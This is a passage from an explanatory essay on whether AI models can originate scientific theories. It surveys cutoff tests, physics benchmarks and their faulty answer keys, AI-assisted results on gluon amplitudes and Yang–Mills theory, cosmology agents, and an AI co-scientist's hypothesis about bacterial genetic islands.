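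The researchers built training sets of equal size in which the monofact rate ranged from 0 to 100%. A material counted as a monofact if its combination of elements appeared only once in the set, and a DNA sequence counted as one if no other sequence in the set overlapped with it by more than 150 letters. In both tasks and both models, discoveries rose steadily with the monofact rate. Longer reasoning produced more discoveries but did not change the trend.

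Variety in the training data could also have explained the result, so the researchers made further sets of 10,000 examples that all covered the same 5,000 combinations of elements and differed only in how many combinations appeared once. Discoveries still rose with the monofact rate. The trend disappeared when they trained the model on the same data three or five times in the second stage, as their theory predicts for a model that becomes less well calibrated. Training on DNA alone helped little with materials.

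The researchers tested gpt-oss-20b on materials that it had not seen but that came from the same database copy as its training data. A higher monofact rate led the model to propose more unseen formulas, both right and wrong. If this holds more widely, training a model never to go beyond its training data would reduce its discoveries as well as its hallucinations, and developers would do better to let it guess and then check the guesses. Checking a theory of the early universe is much harder than checking a formula, which a chemist can do in a laboratory.

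The task in these experiments was quite different from proposing a theory. The model already had the elements and much of the structure, so it mainly had to work out the proportions, and a correct answer was a hypothesis about one material. The scoring was strict, though, because a different formula that met the requirements earned no credit. Models of modest size still got right answers that were not in the database when their training ended, which is hard to reconcile with the view that they only restate past writing.

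### Borrowed ideas

A machine-written proposal that looks new may still have come from somebody else's paper. Earlier evaluations had asked experts how novel such proposals seemed. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025), Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi instead asked 13 experts to look for existing work that resembled 50 machine-written research documents. The experts found that 24% of the documents either paraphrased the method of an existing paper step by step or borrowed heavily from one, without crediting the source. Gupta and Pruthi confirmed these cases with the researchers who wrote the original papers. Automatic plagiarism detectors were poor at catching the copying.

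Most of the other documents also resembled earlier work to some degree, and only a few seemed completely new. The models date from 2025 or before, so the percentage may be different now. Even with newer models, an expert who rates a proposal from memory may not realize that somebody has already published the idea, so a high novelty rating is weak evidence that the idea is new unless someone has searched the literature.

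Mathematics has had similar disputes. When OpenAI announced its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, Spanish mathematicians said the method was theirs. According to RTVE's *El "juego de ecuaciones" que acercó a matemáticos españoles* (2026), OpenAI then corrected its account to acknowledge their contribution. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *El problema de Navier-Stokes, resuelto* (2026) names Diego Córdoba, who had worked on the problem for years, and his former student Luis Martínez Zoroa. The solution was new, but an important part of the method already existed. The invariant subspace paper, by contrast, stated what OpenAI had contributed to it.

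A model that borrows from past writing may still be able to originate ideas, just as people can even though some students plagiarize. But borrowing makes it harder to establish that a model's ideas are original.

### Cutoff tests

There are two ways to make sure a model has not recalled its answer. One is to wait for it to predict something nobody knows and then confirm the prediction in a laboratory. RAND argued that such a result would be hard to dismiss because the answer could not be in the training data. The other is a cutoff test, which withholds from the model a discovery people have already made.

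Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed the best-known version of this test. Developers would train a system only on knowledge from before 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, Albert Einstein's 1915 theory that gravity is the curvature of space and time. The theory is a good target because evaluators could check the system's version by calculation, without judging how much it sounded like Einstein.

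By 1911 astronomers knew that the point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun was moving around the Sun slightly too fast. Newcomb, the astronomer who doubted powered flight, had put the unexplained part at about 43 seconds of arc per century (a second of arc is 1/3,600 of a degree). In general relativity, the extra turn in each orbit is:

extra turn = 6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

M is the Sun's mass, c is the speed of light, a is half the long axis of the orbit, and e measures how stretched the orbit is. For Mercury, this comes to about 0.1035 seconds of arc per orbit, or 43 seconds of arc over the roughly 415 orbits it completes in a century. If a machine proposed a theory that produced this number without any adjustment, and that also agreed with Newton's theory where Newton's works, it would be a remarkable achievement whatever words the machine used.

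By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent, so a model trained on writing up to that year would start with important parts of general relativity. A 1904 cutoff would make it much harder for the model to arrive at the theory.

Several people have trained models on old text alone. In 2025 a group led from the University of Zurich announced Ranke-4B, a set of four-billion-parameter models with training cutoffs between 1913 and 1946, mainly as a tool for historians. In 2026 Michael Hla trained a small model on text from before 1900 and gave it the results of landmark experiments to see whether it would arrive at quantum mechanics or relativity. He judged it too small to reason well, but it sometimes stated that light consists of definite quantities of energy, and it suggested that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent.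 These statements are hypotheses at most, because the model did not derive the consequences that would make them part of a theory.

In 2026, Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released talkie, a larger model with 13 billion parameters, trained on text published before 1931. They showed it examples of programs in Python, a computer language from 1991, and asked it to write others. It managed only very simple ones. Once, given a program that encodes a message by shifting each letter along the alphabet, it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. That is a tiny step, but the model had to apply the idea of an inverse to a kind of text that did not exist when its sources were written.

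### Leakage, scarce text and failure

Cutoff tests are vulnerable to leakage, in which later knowledge gets into the model. Libraries sometimes record the wrong date for a book, and an old book may have a modern introduction or footnotes. An early version of talkie contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933. Using a modern model in training can also introduce modern writing habits. Levine and colleagues used Claude to judge talkie's answers while teaching it to converse, and one early version began to write in the style of internet lists.

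The questions can also give away part of the answer. Someone who asks a model to reconcile gravity with special relativity has already told it which problem to work on and which two theories to connect. Hla's choice of experiments gave his model similar help, since physicists in 1900 did not know which of their many puzzling results would matter. BACON's designers also helped their program this way when they chose its columns of data.

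Scarce text is a harder problem. Levine and colleagues had about 260 billion tokens, and the Zurich group used 80 billion. Felin and Holweg put the training text of the largest models of early 2024 at about 13 trillion tokens, which is 50 times the first figure and more than 160 times the second. Much of the old text also comes from scanned pages full of errors, which make it less useful for training. With so little to learn from, a model with a 1911 cutoff will probably reason much worse than a current one.

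A failure by such a model would therefore be weak evidence that text-trained models cannot propose theories. If a small model has a 99% chance of failing when text-trained models can in principle propose theories, and a 100% chance when they cannot, its failure hardly changes the odds. Researchers could make a failure more informative by first checking whether the model can solve ordinary physics problems from its own period, such as calculating a planet's orbit from Newton's laws. A model that cannot do this should not be expected to propose a replacement for those laws.

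We would learn more from a failure by a model as capable as today's best. Using the illustrative figures given earlier for a test on inflation, failure would lower the estimated probability that AI will soon match leading theorists from 30% to about 18%. That reduction is meaningful but not decisive, because nearly every physicist alive in 1911 also failed to find general relativity. A fairer test would cover many discoveries, including modest ones that several people made independently, and would account for how many attempts humans and AI each had.

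Wolf suggests testing models on a discovery too recent for them to know about. This avoids the shortage of old text, because a current model can use everything it has learned. Researchers can also repeat the test with each new generation of models. But the model's training data would end only months before the discovery, when early versions of the idea may already have been circulating. Evaluators would also be comparing the model's proposal with a theory so new that nobody could yet say whether it was right.

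## Solving problems and proposing theories in physics and cosmology

Physicists can keep a model from recalling its answer without a cutoff test by asking questions whose answers nobody has published. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 50 such problems, collected from specialists in eleven areas of theoretical physics.

Most contributors changed an assumption in a calculation from one of their recent papers, which gave a new answer that nobody could guess from the old one. Others supplied unpublished results from their notes. Chandra and colleagues call these "turn-the-crank" problems, because the solver extends a known result with known techniques. They estimate that a world expert without AI could solve a typical one in about a day or less, and that experts in neighbouring specialties would need much longer. Almost every problem has a numerical answer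 that a program can check.

Each agent attempted the problems on two tracks. It could search the web and run code on the realistic track, as a physicist's assistant would, but could only run code on the isolated track. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems (98%) with web access, at an average cost of $2.33, and 46 (92%) without it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 on each track. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which anyone can download, solved 27 with web access and 25 without.

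Chandra and colleagues ran each agent only once per track, so a gap of three problems could be chance. The high scores without web access are more informative. Many of the problems need detailed formulas from the literature, so the models must have memorised a good deal of it. As far as Chandra and colleagues know, the final answers were not publicly available, but some contributors had used AI tools to work them out, and the answers could have leaked.

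At first Astra seemed to have failed several more problems. When Chandra and colleagues went back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions, and Astra's answer was right in every case. This kind of check finds human errors only where the agent disagrees with the answer key, so it would have missed any mistake that Astra and the specialists both made.

Chandra and colleagues conclude that some models may already surpass the best human researchers at concrete calculations. This is their judgement, since no physicist took the test under the same conditions for comparison. But any one physicist could attempt only a fraction of the 50 problems, and nobody could solve them for $2.33 each.

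### A universe with six hidden dimensions

Six of the problems concern gravitation and cosmology, and both Astra and Opus 5.5 solved all six on both tracks. One problem supposes that space has extra dimensions, curled up into small surfaces that curve everywhere like a saddle. Three such surfaces give six hidden dimensions. Under general relativity, the sizes of the surfaces can change over time, and the solver has to work out how the visible universe expands as a result.

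The solver begins by rewriting Einstein's equations so that they describe only the dimensions we see. The sizes of the surfaces, R₁, R₂ and R₃, then act like fields that fill ordinary space, and their curvature gives space an energy density:

energy density ∝ (1/R₁² + 1/R₂² + 1/R₃²) / (R₁R₂R₃)²

The energy falls as the surfaces grow, so they keep growing, much as a ball keeps rolling downhill. Next, the solver looks for an attractor, a pattern of growth that the system approaches from many different starting points. Here all three surfaces grow in step, and a single field φ can describe them together. In suitable units the energy falls as e^(−λφ), and for n surfaces the steepness is:

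λ² = 2(n + 1)/n

For three surfaces, λ² is 8/3, which is the first number in the answer. With energy of this form, the visible universe grows in proportion to time raised to the power 2/λ², which is a standard result. That power is n/(n + 1), or 3/4 for three surfaces, which is the second number.

The last part is to determine whether a similar expansion is possible if a sphere replaces one of the surfaces. It is not, because a sphere curves the opposite way, which makes its term in the energy negative. The three terms can then no longer balance in the way that kept the surfaces growing in step.

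A cosmologist might also notice that the power in the formula, n/(n + 1), is less than 1 for any number of surfaces, so the expansion always slows down. Inflation needs a power greater than 1, so explaining it would require changing the model, which is not part of the problem.

### Where calculation comes in research

Chandra and colleagues describe theoretical physics as a sequence in which physicists construct a theory, ask the right broad questions of it, turn those questions into definite calculations and carry them out. Their test covers only the last stage. In the problem about hidden dimensions, someone had already assumed general relativity in ten dimensions, chosen the shape of the surfaces, decided that the attractor was worth finding and named the three numbers to report.

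Guth went through the whole sequence when he worked out inflation. An agent like Astra could now calculate in moments how much expansion he needed, but that was his last step.

In the one problem that no agent solved, the agents had to work backwards from a curve to a short differential equation that produces it, much as BACON looked for a law in a table. The intended equation contains derivatives of fractional order and a term that depends on the curve's value one unit of time earlier, which stretches the usual meaning of "differential equation". Chandra and colleagues grant that this might seem unfair, but point out that physicists with noisy data sometimes have to relax their starting assumptions too. In a separate chat, Astra guessed that the equation needed both unusual ingredients but did not search thoroughly enough to find it. A single trick question is weak evidence, though this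 one is closer to finding a law than a calculation with given equations is.

In October 2026 Chandra and colleagues wrote that autonomous agents had not yet achieved a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics, though they had in mathematics. One reason they give is that agents, in their experience, are poor at changing direction. Researchers must pick a suitable problem before there is a definite calculation to do, and their first choice often turns out to be too hard. A good researcher then finds a simpler problem that is just as interesting. Chandra and colleagues also say that agents lack physicists' taste in problems and tend to fix on details that people find dull.

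These explanations rest on the researchers' own experience, which they say they cannot quantify. Timing could also explain part of the gap. The researchers say agents became able to do such work with little supervision only in the past few months, so the lack of a breakthrough by October is weak evidence of what the same agents might do in a few years. The test could not have revealed a breakthrough, because Chandra and colleagues had advised contributors to publish important results instead of submitting them.

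### Faulty answer keys

Astra's score is far higher than those reported for earlier physics tests, partly because many of the earlier scores were wrong. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists, mostly at Yale, check whether each apparent mistake on six widely used question sets came from the model, the grading program, or a faulty question or answer key. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after they fixed the problems with the grading, questions and answer keys.

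| Test | Questions before | Questions after | GPT-5.6-Sol before | GPT-5.6-Sol after | Claude Fable 5 before | Claude Fable 5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UGPhysics | 100 | 82 | 83.0 | 92.1 | 78.3 | 87.8 |
| PHYBench | 100 | 87 | 26.5 | 90.2 | 39.5 | 87.6 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 74 | 13.0 | 94.6 | 7.5 | 84.8 |
| HLE-Physics | 202 | 116 | 47.3 | 78.7 | 47.0 | 75.7 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 49 | 61.0 | 87.2 | 53.5 | 85.2 |
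| CritPt | 70 | 54 | 32.3 | 87.5 | 28.6 | 78.2 |

The first three tests draw on existing exercises and examinations, and specialists wrote the other three. The physicists examined 152 apparent failures on the first three and attributed only four to the model. One question asks for the tension in a rope around three balls of weight P. GPT-5.6-Sol answered P/(3√6), and the answer key had √6P/18. The two are equal, but the grading program gave no marks because the expressions look different.

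The corrected scores depend partly on which questions were removed. On the first four tests, the physicists reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt, and they removed the faulty ones. The corrected version of HLE-Physics has 86 fewer questions. If the model had failed all 86, removing them would by itself raise its score from 47% to about 82%, which is more than the rise in the table. Removing faulty questions is fair, but the physicists did not give the same scrutiny to questions on which the model's answers had been marked correct.

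CMT-Benchmark, which covers the theory of solids and liquids, is a cleaner comparison because the physicists kept 49 of its 50 questions and used the same grader before and after their repairs. GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose by 26 points after they repaired 29 questions, for example by adding a missing assumption. On CritPt, the model scored 83% on the 56 questions the physicists audited, even before they repaired any. They didn't have the official answers, so they derived their own. Most of the difference between the 83% and the published 32% seems to come from how the answers were graded.

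The low scores had suggested that models could do advanced mathematics but not physics. That is no longer a good argument against AI theorists. But the corrected results cover only questions with a definite final answer, which belong to the same late stage of research that *TheoPhysEval* tests.

### Whole research projects

Agents do much worse when they have to plan the work themselves. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 56 tasks that 42 physicists created from their own research. The agent receives a brief like one a supervisor might give at the start of a project. It has to find the relevant literature, choose a method, carry out the research and write a paper. A program checks the numerical results, and another AI agent grades the work against criteria that the original researcher wrote. To pass, an agent must get every required number right and meet every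 essential criterion.

Opus 5.5 did best, passing 46 of its 168 attempts (27.4%), while GPT-6 Astra passed 23.2%. Opus 5.5 got all the numbers right in 45.8% of its attempts, but about four in ten of those failed on the essential criteria.

Physicists read all 168 attempts from a set of Astra runs at a slightly lower effort setting to see what had gone wrong. Of the 143 attempts marked as failures, 48% involved reasoning that was not rigorous enough, 34% poor physical intuition and 27% poor use of the literature, with some attempts having more than one of these problems. Lack of physics knowledge was rarely the cause. In a typical lapse of rigour, the agent checked its result with a method that relied on the same mistaken assumption, so the check could not expose the error. In other lapses, it kept adjusting the wrong part of a calculation because it did not recognise where the error was.

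These weaknesses matter for theorising. Guth himself found the fatal flaw in his first version of inflation. An agent that tests an idea only in ways that assume it is true would have been less likely to find the flaw.

The figures do not measure the gap between agents and human researchers. The contributors reported spending more than 8,000 hours on the original projects, or roughly 140 hours each, while agents had at most ten hours and no supervisor to consult. No human attempted the tasks under those limits. The physicists' own papers or manuscripts, where available, scored 96% on average, but the physicists had also written the criteria. Nine of Astra's 143 failures were grading errors, a much smaller share than Ansari and colleagues found in the older tests.

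### A formula for gluons

Models have also contributed to published physics, including a February 2026 result about gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists use a quantity called a scattering amplitude to calculate how likely particles are to scatter in a given way. They can find the amplitude by adding up Feynman diagrams, each of which represents one way the process could happen, but the number of diagrams grows faster than exponentially with the number of particles. The sum is sometimes surprisingly simple. In 1986, Stephen Parke and Tomasz Taylor found a one-term formula for any number of gluons when two have negative helicity, one of two possible spin orientations, and the rest have positive helicity. The formula covers only "tree-level" diagrams, the simplest kind, which have no loops.

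According to textbooks, the tree-level amplitude is zero if only one gluon has negative helicity. Each of the n gluons has a polarisation vector, which must be multiplied by another polarisation vector or by a momentum. The reference direction can be chosen so that the product of any two polarisation vectors is zero. A nonzero term would then need n momenta, but the diagrams supply at most n − 2, so every term vanishes.

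Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026), in *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, point out an exception. If the momenta line up in a special way, which they call half-collinear, that reference direction makes the vectors infinite and the argument fails. This alignment cannot occur in a real collision because it requires complex momenta or a spacetime with two time dimensions, both of which theorists use to study the structure of their equations.

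OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026) and the paper itself describe how people and models divided the work:

1. The physicists chose the problem and identified the half-collinear case.
2. They worked out the amplitudes by hand for three, four, five and six gluons. The expressions had one, two, eight and 32 terms.
3. GPT-5.2 Pro greatly simplified these expressions for the case where one gluon turns into all the others. It then saw a pattern and proposed a formula for any number of gluons, a product of simple factors that always equals 1, −1 or 0.
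4. An internal OpenAI model worked for about 12 hours, arrived at the same formula and proved it.
5. The physicists checked the formula with a standard step-by-step method for building amplitudes, and against general rules such as how an amplitude behaves when one gluon's energy approaches zero.

GPT-5.2 Pro generalised its gluon formula from four cases, as Balmer did his from four spectral lines. Balmer had no theory that explained his formula, but the gluon formula follows from a theory that physicists have had for decades, which is why a model could prove it within a day.

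Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) credits GPT-5.2 with a real contribution but argues that the key insight was knowing where to look, which it traces to earlier work by Edward Witten and others. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, but the paper GPT-5.2 contributed to also cites Witten on this point. OpenAI had an interest too, since two of that paper's five authors represent it. One of them, Alexandru Lupsasca, had joined the company after its model took less than half an hour to do calculations that had taken him far more effort, the Harvard Gazette (2026) reports.

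Nima Arkani-Hamed, a physicist at the Institute for Advanced Study who did not write the paper, told OpenAI he had long suspected that computers could take over the search for simple formulas. In his experience, the search for deeper structure often begins with such formulas. Guevara and colleagues say the role of these amplitudes in the wider theory is not yet understood, so the work that might lead to new physics has still to be done.

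OpenAI said that GPT-5.2 soon helped extend the result to gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity, using the same method. According to *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026), the full amplitude for five gravitons expands into 44 terms, but in a special region it reduces to a product of three short factors.

### Proving that a theory exists

Gluons obey a type of theory that Chen-Ning Yang and Robert Mills proposed in 1954. DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026) recounts how Yang, at 96, recalled deciding to publish it. The theory seemed to require electrically charged particles with no mass, which do not exist in nature. Yang and Mills published anyway, partly because they found the theory beautiful and partly because field theory was so poorly understood that the problem might disappear. Wolfgang Pauli had reached similar results earlier but withheld them because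 of the same problem. Yang–Mills theory later became a foundation of particle physics.

Physicists get very accurate predictions from Yang–Mills theory by approximation, but nobody had proved that its equations define a consistent quantum theory in four-dimensional spacetime. *Yang-Mills Exists*, a post on the physics blog 4gravitons (2026), calls this a longstanding problem in mathematical physics. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof by one of its models. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* also lists results on quantum chromodynamics, the full theory of quarks and gluons, and on "completions" of the Standard Model, the theory of all the known particles and every force except gravity. DoNews notes that the proof answers only half of the Yang–Mills question. The other half is to prove that the theory has a mass gap, which means that its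 lightest particle has a mass above zero.

OpenAI described its manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and asked outside experts to interpret them. David Gross, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on the strong force, chairs the physics committee. On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking that the definitions in the computer-checked version of the proof matched the ones physicists and mathematicians use.

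The committee had finished reviewing the first submission by 25 November. Douglas and colleagues explain that a computer can confirm that a formal proof is valid, but people have to judge whether the theorem it proves is the one announced. OpenAI's first theorem was slightly too weak to establish that the model had constructed Yang–Mills theory rather than another theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests.

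This is a much greater achievement than solving any of the benchmark problems, but it comes at the same stage of research. Yang and Mills proposed the theory 72 years earlier, and mathematicians had long ago stated what a proof of its existence would require. Pauli's silence also suggests that a proof of consistency would have helped little in 1954. He doubted the theory because of the particles it seemed to predict, and a proof would not have removed them.

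The work on completions may come closer to proposing a theory. The Standard Model probably breaks down mathematically at extremely short distances. A completion is a larger theory that agrees with it at energies physicists can reach and stays consistent at every scale. DoNews describes the completion from OpenAI's model as a grand unified theory, which would treat the separate forces as aspects of a single force. Physicists have proposed such theories since the 1970s, so it matters whether the model devised a new one or showed that a known one is consistent. It also matters whether the theory predicts anything new, such as how quickly protons decay. The committee released the remaining material from OpenAI on 25 November and marked all of it as unassessed.

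### Machines in cosmology

Cosmologists have open puzzles much like the ones Guth faced. They do not know what dark energy is. They also disagree about how fast the universe is expanding now, a problem known as the Hubble tension. Measurements of the early universe give a rate of about 67 kilometres per second per megaparsec, while measurements of nearby galaxies give about 73. A machine could easily add to the hundreds of explanations already published, but it is hard to find one that fits all the data. Chandra and colleagues' statement that agents had made no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics applies to these puzzles too.

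So far, cosmologists have mostly used AI to analyse data. Denario, which an international team described in 2025, is a group of agents that can turn a dataset into a paper. Some agents propose an idea and criticise it, and others search the literature, plan the analysis, write and run the code, and draft and review the text. Its developers published examples from about ten fields, including astrophysics, biology and chemistry, and asked specialists to assess them.

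Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems to be the main authors, accepted one Denario paper. The paper applies a technique inspired by quantum physics to the histories of dark matter clumps to estimate properties of the universe, such as its density. It offers a new way to measure quantities in the standard model of cosmology but does not propose an alternative to that model. Denario is built on language models from 2025, so its results are weak evidence of what the same setup could do with current ones.

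Training a neural network on the accepted theory may get in the way of finding a new one. In *Transfer Learning Beyond the Standard Model*, Veena Krishnaraj, Adrian Bayer and colleagues trained networks on simulated universes that follow the standard model of cosmology, then on universes with something extra, such as neutrinos that have mass or a modified law of gravity. The initial training often meant that the networks needed far fewer of the new simulations, which take a lot of computing to run. But it could also hinder learning when the new physics had almost the same effect on the data as a change in one of the standard model's parameters.

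Neutrinos show how this can happen. They move too fast to gather in small clumps, so giving them mass reduces how strongly matter clusters on small scales. The approximate reduction is:

fractional loss of clustering power ≈ 8 × (neutrinos' share of all matter)

If the masses of the three types of neutrino add up to 0.1 electronvolts, neutrinos make up about 0.75% of matter and reduce clustering power on small scales by about 6%. Lowering σ₈, the standard measure of how clumpy matter is, by 3% has almost the same effect on those scales, because clustering power depends on the square of σ₈. A network trained only on standard universes will have learned to attribute any such loss of power to a lower σ₈, and has to unlearn this before it can recognise neutrino mass.

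This resembles Felin and Holweg's worry about a model trained on the writings of 1633, but here researchers observed the effect in an experiment. However, the networks were asked only to estimate quantities, not to suggest other explanations for the data. Human cosmologists also tend to fit new data with the standard model first. In practice, a system meant to look for new physics should be trained on many kinds of universe from the start.

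A program has also proposed new versions of inflation. The theory does not specify the exact shape of the potential, the energy curve that its field rolls down, and physicists have suggested many shapes. In *Optimal Inflationary Potentials* (2023), Tomás Sousa and colleagues had a computer generate every simple formula it could build from a small set of operations. The computer then calculated what each formula implied for observations of the sky and scored it by description length, roughly the amount of information needed to state the formula, its constants and its remaining errors. Short formulas that fit the data well score best.

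A simple family of potentials shows what such a program has to calculate. If the energy is proportional to the field raised to the power m, inflation predicts:

spectral index ≈ 1 − (m + 2)/(2N)

N measures how much the universe grew while the patterns we now see were forming, and is usually about 60. With m = 2 the index is 0.967, which agrees well with the Planck satellite's 0.9651. With m = 1 it is 0.975, which is closer to the newer combined value of 0.9743. So a modest change in the data can change which formula looks best. Both potentials also predict stronger gravitational waves from the early universe than observations allow.

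Sousa and colleagues also tried a version of the score that used a simple language model to favour formulas that physicists might be able to justify theoretically. They presented the results as candidates for which physicists might later find such a justification. The program looked for formulas for inflation much as BACON did for planetary orbits, but it searched every simple formula instead of following a few rules. The search covered different shapes for the curve, but Linde and other physicists had already proposed in the early 1980s that a field rolling down a curve made the universe expand.

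## Discoveries and theories in evolutionary biology

Physicists can often check a theoretical result against an equation. Evolutionary biologists can do this less often, because their theories concern living things with particular histories, and almost every biological rule has exceptions. Two widely reported machine results bear on evolution. One explains how certain pieces of DNA move between species of bacteria, and the other is an unfamiliar set of genes in viruses that infect bacteria.

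### Models, mechanisms and histories

Suppose a new mountain range splits a population of flies in two. Each half picks up its own mutations, and natural selection removes those that work badly with the other genes in that half. But nothing has tested the mutations from one side alongside those from the other. If the flies meet again and interbreed, some of the new combinations may kill the hybrids or leave them sterile, and the two halves become separate species. Theodosius Dobzhansky and Hermann Muller developed this explanation in the 1930s and 1940s. In 1995 Allen Orr drew a prediction from it. If the halves differ at K places in their DNA, the number of pairs that could clash is:

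pairs = K(K − 1)/2

Ten genetic differences form 45 possible pairs and twenty form 190, so doubling the differences should roughly quadruple the number of pairs that clash. In 2010, two teams found this kind of acceleration, one in fruit flies and the other in seeds from crosses between relatives of the tomato.

This theory of how new species form includes a mathematical model that counts the possible incompatibilities between genes. It also includes a mechanism, which is that genes that have never been in the same organism can fail to work together. To apply the theory to two real species, a biologist also has to show that their ancestors separated and diverged. Many plant species don't fit the theory, because they formed within a generation or two when their chromosomes doubled, without a slow build-up of differences. Biologists have kept the theory, and they study how often each process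 happens and in which organisms.

Many disputes in the field are about how common something is. In 1968 Motoo Kimura proposed that most of the changes that spread through a species' DNA make no difference to survival. A population of N animals has 2N copies of each gene, since each animal carries two. If each copy mutates at a rate μ, then 2Nμ new mutations appear in every generation. A mutation with no effect on survival has a 1 in 2N chance of eventually replacing every other version. The rate at which neutral changes take over is therefore:

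2Nμ × 1/(2N) = μ

Population size cancels out of the formula for the rate at which neutral mutations become fixed in a population. Nobody disputes this algebra, and an LLM can reproduce it easily. But no derivation can settle how many of the changes in real DNA are neutral, which biologists have argued about for more than fifty years.

Fine, Creeggan and colleagues argue in their eLife essay *The power of theory in the life sciences* (2026) that the main role of theory in biology is to unify. They draw on the philosopher Philip Kitcher, who thought a good theory explains a growing number of observations with a few principles. Before Darwin, naturalists commonly explained the features of organisms by creation or divine purpose. Darwin replaced these explanations with what Kitcher calls "Darwinian histories", which trace how a particular group changed step by step. The same principles later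 explained findings about embryos, fossils and where species live.

Fine and colleagues also quote the biologist Ernst Mayr, who described Darwin's theory as a "novel integration of previously established facts". If Mayr was right, the most important theory in biology was a recombination of known ideas, as inflation and kin selection were. Their other main example is the physicist Erwin Schrödinger, who proposed in the 1940s that a stable molecule must carry heredity in a kind of code. He offered no new data, but he influenced the people who later worked out the structure of DNA.

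Biologists have also postulated things long before anyone found them, including genes, receptors and ion channels (Aghayeva, 2026, *On the Role of Theory in Biology*). So biologists can make bold predictions despite the exceptions and the history, though both make it harder to tell whether a failed prediction refutes a theory or only shows where it stops applying.

### Where machines have an advantage

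The literature of biology is too large for anyone to read. Fine and colleagues point out that no researcher can follow all the competing hypotheses, so connections between specialties may go unnoticed. They suggest that biologists publish their claims in a form that software can search. An LLM has learned from far more of this literature than any biologist has read, which should help with the sort of integration Mayr described.

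Biologists also have far more data than they used to. *Whither systems biology* explains that theoretical biology lost standing partly because early theorists had too little data to constrain their ideas, and partly because experimenters had trouble testing those ideas. DNA sequencing has done much to solve the first problem, at least for questions about ancestry.

Another advantage is that models of evolution take little computing power to run. A machine could propose a rule for when altruism spreads and test it on a million simulated populations overnight, which gives the kind of quick score that reinforcement learning needs. But a simulation only shows what follows from its assumptions, so someone still has to find out whether those assumptions hold for real birds or wasps.

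More data and better predictions don't necessarily produce a theory. Fine and colleagues discuss "virtual cells", models meant to predict how a cell will respond to a mutation or a change in its surroundings. They warn that such a model could predict correctly from statistical patterns that don't match how the cell actually works, much as the network trained on orbits predicted the motion of planets without using the law of gravity.

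### Unwritten knowledge and easy stories

Some knowledge of organisms never reaches the literature. Hamilton had collected insects since boyhood, and someone who has watched wasps for years has a sense of which behaviours are common and which textbook claims to doubt. Large datasets raise a related difficulty. *The challenges of big data biology* (Leonelli, 2019) includes context and practical know-how among the issues that arise when biologists interpret such data.

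AI agents have had trouble with unwritten conventions even in routine work. Laura Luebbert and her team asked several research agents, including versions of Claude and GPT, to retrieve sequences from NCBI Virus, a database virologists use all the time. Even the strongest models were not consistently accurate enough to build a reliable dataset. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% when the team gave them a purpose-built tool. Some unwritten knowledge is therefore easy to supply once people notice that a machine lacks it, though a naturalist's intuition about wasps would be harder to build into a tool.

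A more serious problem is that explanations in evolutionary biology are easy to invent. Giraffes may have long necks because they reach higher leaves, because males fight with their necks, because they can see lions sooner or because they lose heat faster. An LLM could suggest twenty more explanations in seconds. In 1979, Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin complained that biologists accepted stories like these too readily, without asking whether the trait was an adaptation.

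Biologists can sometimes derive testable predictions from such stories. If giraffes' long necks evolved for fighting, males should have longer necks for their size than females, but biologists found no such difference in several sets of measurements. Each test takes fieldwork, though, so a machine that produces explanations faster than biologists can test them adds little unless it also picks out the good ones.

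The biophysicist Rob Phillips says that most cell biologists who use theory at all put it in the last figure of a paper, as a model proposed after the experiments. He prefers theory in the first figure, as a mathematical prediction about experiments nobody has done. An LLM can write a model to explain almost any result after the fact, so a prediction made before the experiments is much better evidence of ability.

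### A hypothesis about borrowed tails

José Penadés and Tiago Costa, microbiologists at Imperial College London, tested whether an AI system could predict a result it could not have looked up. They study phages, viruses that infect bacteria. A typical phage has a head, which holds its DNA, and a tail, which attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA. The tail largely determines which bacteria the phage can enter, and most phages can enter only a few kinds.

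Bacteria also carry stretches of DNA called phage-inducible chromosomal islands, which hijack a phage's reproduction to spread. In Imperial College London's *‘Microbial piracy’ uncovers new way to fight drug-resistant infections*, Penadés calls them "a parasite of a parasite". Some of these islands, called cf-PICIs, make their own heads but no tails. Biologists had found the same cf-PICIs in quite different species of bacteria, which was puzzling because an island that depends on a phage's tail should be confined to the few hosts the phage can enter.

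The team solved the puzzle by experiment. According to the blog post *ay ay ay ai*, the islands release tailless heads, which attach outside the cell to tails released by other cells. Some of the tails come from phages of other bacterial species. The hybrid particle can then enter any bacteria that its tail fits.

The researchers had submitted this result to a journal but had not made it public when they asked Google's AI co-scientist how the same islands came to be in so many species. The co-scientist is a group of agents built on the Gemini model. Some of the agents propose hypotheses, and others criticise them, compare them in pairs and refine the winners. The researchers also gave the system a short background document and earlier papers. After two days it returned five ranked hypotheses. The first was that the islands attach to the tails of many different phages, which widens the range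 of bacteria the islands can enter.

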